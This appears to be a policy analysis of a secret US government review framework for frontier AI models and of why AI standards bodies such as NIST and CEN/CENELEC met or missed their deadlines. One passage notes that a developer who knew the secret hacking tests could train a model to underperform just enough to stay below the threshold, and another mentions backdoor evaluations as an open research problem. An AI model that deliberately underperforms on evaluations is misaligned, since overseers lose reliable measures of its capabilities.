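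OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

There is less evidence about what happened after 1 August. According to Nolan, the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the government has not published a list of participants or of the models it has reviewed. The 28 messages in the court index are the best sign that the process is in use. They tell AI companies which partners may have early access to a covered model. The latest is dated 17 September, almost seven weeks after the deadline. The index does not name the companies or the models.

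### The case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework is still evolving, the Daily Signal reported.

The security argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is convincing. A developer who knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to fail just enough of them to stay below the threshold. Details of how the government stores unreleased models could help a thief. Foreign hackers could use a list of trusted partners to identify organisations that had early access to a powerful model and might be easier to break into than its developer. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive information about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

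The same argument seems much weaker for the procedure, because hackers would gain nothing useful from knowing how long a developer must wait for a decision or whether a rejected partner can appeal. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The claim that the framework is still changing is also a weak reason not to publish it. NIST regularly publishes drafts and revises them after comments. An early version would let outside experts point out mistakes before companies built their release plans around it.

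### Checking the tests

Secret tests are common, but outsiders usually have some other way to judge them. For example, CAISI keeps one of its benchmarks private but publishes scores and a description of its method. The NSA has published neither for the new process.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark overestimates one model's hacking ability, or misses a dangerous skill in another, nobody outside the process has the information to notice.

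The Federation proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre. Their staff already do classified work for the government, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would take time and money, and a centre that relies on the Defense Department for funding may hesitate to criticise the NSA. The arrangement would still be better than having no independent check, and the tests could stay classified.

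OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Other developers can use those reports to improve their safeguards. But Protect Democracy says these developers can't find out whether the government tests for the behaviour the reports describe, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered.

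### Smaller companies and open models

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. A company that wasn't at the meeting can't easily decide whether to take part, because it doesn't know what it would have to hand over or how the government would protect that material.

Many developers lose little by missing the review, because the framework probably wouldn't cover their less advanced models. Early access to other companies' models may matter more, since a small security firm that receives a powerful model weeks after its larger rivals could lose customers to them. The government says it used confidential customer lists to choose trusted partners, which suggests that existing customers of the leading AI companies have a better chance of being chosen than outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists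 recommends that NIST publish criteria for becoming a partner, based on what an organisation does.

The framework could help or hurt open-weight models. Their developers avoid the delay and cost of a review, which may help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials told companies in August that they might add open models to the framework later.

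Leaving these models out also creates a security gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who argued that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it relies on companies that want to cooperate with Washington. This reasonably explains leaving out Chinese developers, but not American companies such as Nvidia, which also release open models. An open release can't be undone, so testing beforehand is arguably more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

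### Is it a licence in practice?

Critics with different politics have compared the process to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the same case, arguing that the Anthropic shutdown, ten days after Trump signed the order, showed other companies what could happen if they refused a government request.

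Unlike a licensing requirement, the order does not make it illegal to release a model without approval. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed mandatory approval without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

But if the government takes a company's new model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's for 18 days, the company may lose customers before a judge hears the case, even if it would win in court. A developer with a model worth billions of dollars would probably accept a 30-day review to avoid that risk. No leading company appears to have publicly refused a review, so nobody knows how the government would respond.

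The process therefore seems to affect the largest closed developers almost as licensing would, although its legal basis is much weaker. It also lacks some of the usual safeguards of licensing, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge the decision in court. It warns that without published rules, an administration could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's for political or financial reasons. There is no public evidence that officials have done this under the framework, but the secrecy would make it difficult to detect.

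## Why some deadlines were met and others missed

Standards bodies met their deadlines most often when one office controlled the text and the job was to extend or summarise existing work. Funding seems to have had more effect on how much work an agency could take on than on whether it finished on time. Political changes mainly affected what happened to documents after the deadline. Some of the lateness needs no special explanation, because US agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets for them.

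### How often agencies are on time

That figure comes from *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study of binding regulations. Of the more than 4,320 deadlines it took from the Unified Agenda, a government list of planned and recent rules, nearly 2,700 had dates clear enough to check. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) also states that agencies regularly miss such deadlines and sometimes never issue the rule.

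In 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University searched for public evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders and one Act of Congress on AI. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) then tracked implementation of the 2023 AI order line by line, and reported on the first 90 days in *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked 13 of the order's requirements in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024).

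| Study | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Cui and Ho | 45 AI requirements from 2019 and 2020 | Fewer than 40% verifiably done |
| Stanford HAI | 21 tasks due in the 2023 order's first 90 days | 11 verifiably done, 8 in progress, 2 unverifiable |
| GAO | 13 management and hiring tasks in the 2023 order | All 13 done by June 2024 |
| Atherley | Deadlines for regulations, 1995–2014 | 46–51% met |

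The two Stanford studies measured what an outsider could confirm, and some of the unconfirmed work may have been finished but kept secret. The White House, by contrast, was reporting on its own agencies when it said they had completed all 21 of the early tasks.

GAO's perfect score is limited evidence of how well agencies meet deadlines. GAO chose tasks with clear deliverables, such as setting up a council, and two of the 13 only required officials to "consider" something. It also measured whether agencies completed tasks, regardless of whether they were late. For example, it counted a framework for approving new technology for government use as fully implemented, although the responsible agency finished it on 27 June 2024, about five months after the January deadline. None of the 13 tasks belonged to NIST.

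Stanford HAI credits the improvement over earlier orders partly to clearer tasks, named officials and firm timelines. That is plausible, but the tasks due in the first 90 days were probably among the easiest, since agencies were expected to finish them quickly.

Agencies do much better when a court sets the deadline. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 per cent of such deadlines. Courts usually step in after an agency is already late, when it may have done much of the work, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But enforcement probably matters too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, people affected by a delay can sue to compel legally required action, and Congress can write penalties into a statute.

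Nobody appears to have sued to speed up a late AI standard. The closest thing to a penalty was the European Commission's power to write binding rules if the code for general-purpose models was not ready by August 2025. The code was published after its own deadline but before August.

### Control of the text

NIST can publish whatever it has ready on the due date, as it did with its draft guidance on misuse in July 2024. CEN and CENELEC can't publish a harmonised standard until their experts broadly agree and the national standards bodies vote for it.

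The fairest comparison of the two methods is within the EU's AI Act, because the law and the political setting were the same. The 13 experts who led work on the general-purpose code could settle disagreements themselves, and they finished 69 days late. The first harmonised standard was 15 months late, and the others are still unfinished. Some of that difference arose because the code's hardest chapter applies to a few large developers, whereas the standards have to suit everything from exam software to power stations.

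A body that controls its own text can still be late. The Commission was responsible for its high-risk guidelines and published the draft 106 days late. NIST has been responsible for revising its risk framework since July 2025 and has released nothing. Such bodies can also choose to wait, and the Commission had reason to do so while the Digital Omnibus was being negotiated.

Waiting for agreement does bring legal standing, because a harmonised standard can carry the presumption of conformity. That status would be hard to justify for a text that a few officials had written alone.

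It is less clear that agreement improves technical quality. The draft European standard on quality management requires numerical limits in test plans but lets each company choose them, much as NIST's risk framework does. The need for consensus may even discourage setting specific limits in a standard. Experts who all accept that a recruitment tool should treat men and women equally may disagree on whether a gap of 5 percentage points is acceptable, and the easiest compromise is to leave the figure out.

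### Who sits on the committees

The legitimacy of a consensus also depends on who took part in it. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write their standards. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and employers usually cover their time and travel. An expert who works on a standard one day a week for two years spends about 90 days on it. At €600 a day, that costs the employer €54,000, which a large software company can afford more easily than a charity with five staff.

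Corporate Europe Observatory, the group behind the Ombudsman complaint, found in January 2025 that just over half of the AI committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. The committee survey the Commission cited in its reply suggested the opposite, perhaps mainly because it classified consultants differently.

The EU tries to correct the imbalance by subsidising organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. It also funds StandICT.eu, which gives grants to individual experts. This funding helps some people attend, but a trade union with one expert still can't follow several working groups at once.

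Relying on volunteers probably slows the work as well. A manager at NIST can assign an employee to a draft full-time, but the head of a European working group can't order a volunteer to finish a clause by a set date. CEN and CENELEC seem to have recognised this when they asked for a small drafting group in October 2025.

### Money and staff at NIST

NIST's overall budget has been fairly stable. According to its March presentation, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), its laboratory programmes received $857.2 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, and $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. A larger cut may follow in 2027. NIST reported in June that the administration had requested $729.2 million, almost 14 per cent less than in 2026, and that the House of Representatives' version was slightly lower. The agency plans to protect its AI work.

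The 2025 cuts affected NIST's staff more than its enacted budget. The Trump administration dismissed recent hires across the government and offered other employees several months' pay to resign, and NIST lost people both ways. The agency could therefore do less than its flat budget suggests.

CAISI, NIST's testing centre, is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

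IFP also estimated the cost of the tasks in the 2025 AI Action Plan. A minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one that could carry out every task would need $84 million. The higher figure may be too high, because IFP was arguing for a larger budget and got some of its information from evaluation organisations. The administration's budget request for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, close to IFP's minimum.

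Congress has shown interest in giving CAISI more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. According to FedScoop, Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the increase.

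The loss of staff and the change of president are more likely to explain the timing than money alone. NIST had the same laboratory budget in fiscal 2024, when it finished the generative AI and secure software guidance by the July deadline, and in fiscal 2025, when it left the misuse guidance unfinished.

A shortage of money has a stronger effect on which tasks wait. The American law professors Gersen and O'Connell point out in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that setting a deadline for one task moves an agency's resources towards it and away from others. The Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks and a schedule for only one. An office with a few dozen people would naturally do the most urgent work first, and testing a new Chinese model in the week of its launch is more urgent than finishing a guideline with no due date. CAISI also changed leaders repeatedly in 2026, which probably made longer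 projects harder.

### Changes of government

Politicians often use deadlines to protect a policy from their successors. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of US laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for regulations when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It explains this as the governing party's attempt to "lock in" its policies before it loses power.

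An executive order does little to secure a policy because the next president can revoke it in a day. Slow rulemaking makes this worse. Earlier research that Atherley cites found that agencies took 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposed regulation into a final one. At that pace, a draft published on 26 July 2024 would have become final between December 2025 and March 2026, well into the next president's term. NIST can work much faster because its guidance is voluntary, but its second draft on misuse still came out only five days before the revocation.

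Finishing a document gives it some protection. The Generative AI Profile and the secure software guidance both survived the revocation, and Texas has since written the profile into law as part of a legal defence. The misuse guidance, which was still a draft, was never finalised.

But final documents can also lose their force when they contain orders rather than advice. In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, met its deadline to issue instructions on how agencies should use AI, and GAO later counted this among the 13 completed tasks. The policy lasted little more than a year. After the revocation, OMB released two new memoranda, which GAO describes as guidance on accelerating the use and purchase of AI.

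Political attention can also speed up work. The 2026 testing framework was apparently ready within 60 days, with senior White House officials closely involved. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) likewise emphasises the need for senior leadership, based on evidence from the 2023 order.

However, close attention from the White House may make an agency less independent. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had asked CAISI's successor, CAISSI, to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre published a draft on measuring uplift 16 days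 later, so the pause seems to have affected test results more than guidance.

The two name changes appear to have done less harm. They make documents harder to trace, but there is no sign that they delayed any of them.

### Surveys and thresholds

The 2023 order is close to a controlled test of how much the task itself matters, because NIST had several assignments with the same due date, president and budget. It finished the two that extended its existing frameworks. It had no framework to extend for red-teaming, and released only a first draft on the wider subject of misuse.

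By 18 June 2024, 38 days before the deadline, NIST had published drafts of both companion documents. But for the red-teaming guidelines, Stanford HAI's tracker of the order, last updated that day, listed only a request for public comment and statements that the new AI Safety Institute would work on them.

NIST's report on synthetic content fits the same pattern. It mostly describes existing tools, and a survey can be complete without settling which tool is best. Setting a threshold, by contrast, requires showing that a test measures the right danger and that a particular score separates safe models from unsafe ones. For some dangers, nobody knows how to build the test yet. IFP calls evaluations for hidden "backdoors" and resistance to attack "an open research problem", and argues that many more staff could usefully work on it.

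China's experience complicates this explanation. In February 2024, TC260 published pass marks for AI services, including a requirement that 90 per cent of answers be acceptable, although the science was no more mature in China than in the United States. A body with enough authority can set a number early if it accepts that the number will be partly arbitrary. NIST probably finds that harder, because its reputation depends on accurate measurement and companies are free to ignore its guidance.

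Immature science is therefore a good explanation for why NIST's guidance has no thresholds, but it doesn't fully excuse the lack of a red-teaming procedure, which NIST could have written without setting a pass mark.

### Do deadlines make the work worse?

A common objection to deadlines is that they rush agencies, which reduces public input and makes the result worse. Gersen and O'Connell tested part of this with data on US federal agencies. They found that deadlines sped up agencies only modestly, and that agencies working to a deadline were more likely to issue "interim final rules", which take effect before the public has commented. They also warn that deadlines can lower the quality of decisions.

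Atherley's review of other research is consistent with this. It cites studies that link faster rulemaking to weaker economic analysis and a greater risk of mistakes when agencies put the rules into practice. One study argues that deadlines increase delay, because agencies respond by setting overly optimistic target dates.

One weakness of this evidence is that, as Gersen and O'Connell's own results show, deadlines tend to fall on the most important rules, which are likely to be harder and more controversial than the rest. A simple comparison of rules with and without deadlines may therefore understate how much deadlines speed up the work, and make them appear to cause problems that came from the subject.

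A body that hurries can also consult the public after it publishes. GAO found in 2012 that agencies that had skipped the usual comment period often asked for comments afterwards and frequently amended their rules in response. Companies had to follow the first version in the meantime, a risk that the voting shortcut CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 also carries.

The AI cases only partly support the objection. NIST gave the public about five weeks to comment on its April 2024 drafts, while the risk framework went through about 18 months of consultation, workshops and drafts. The extra time gave more people a chance to take part, but the framework is no more specific than the Generative AI Profile, and in places it is less specific.

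Consultation seems to have mattered more for the misuse guidance. The second draft, which came after public comments, was about three times as long as the first and much more detailed, although NIST also weakened some recommendations. Most of the useful detail therefore arrived after the deadline, when the order did not require NIST to finish by a set date.

A separate deadline for the final text might have helped. If the order had allowed three more months, that deadline would have fallen in late October 2024, before the election. But NIST would then have had less than seven weeks after comments closed to revise the draft, and might have had to leave out some of the material that made the second version better.
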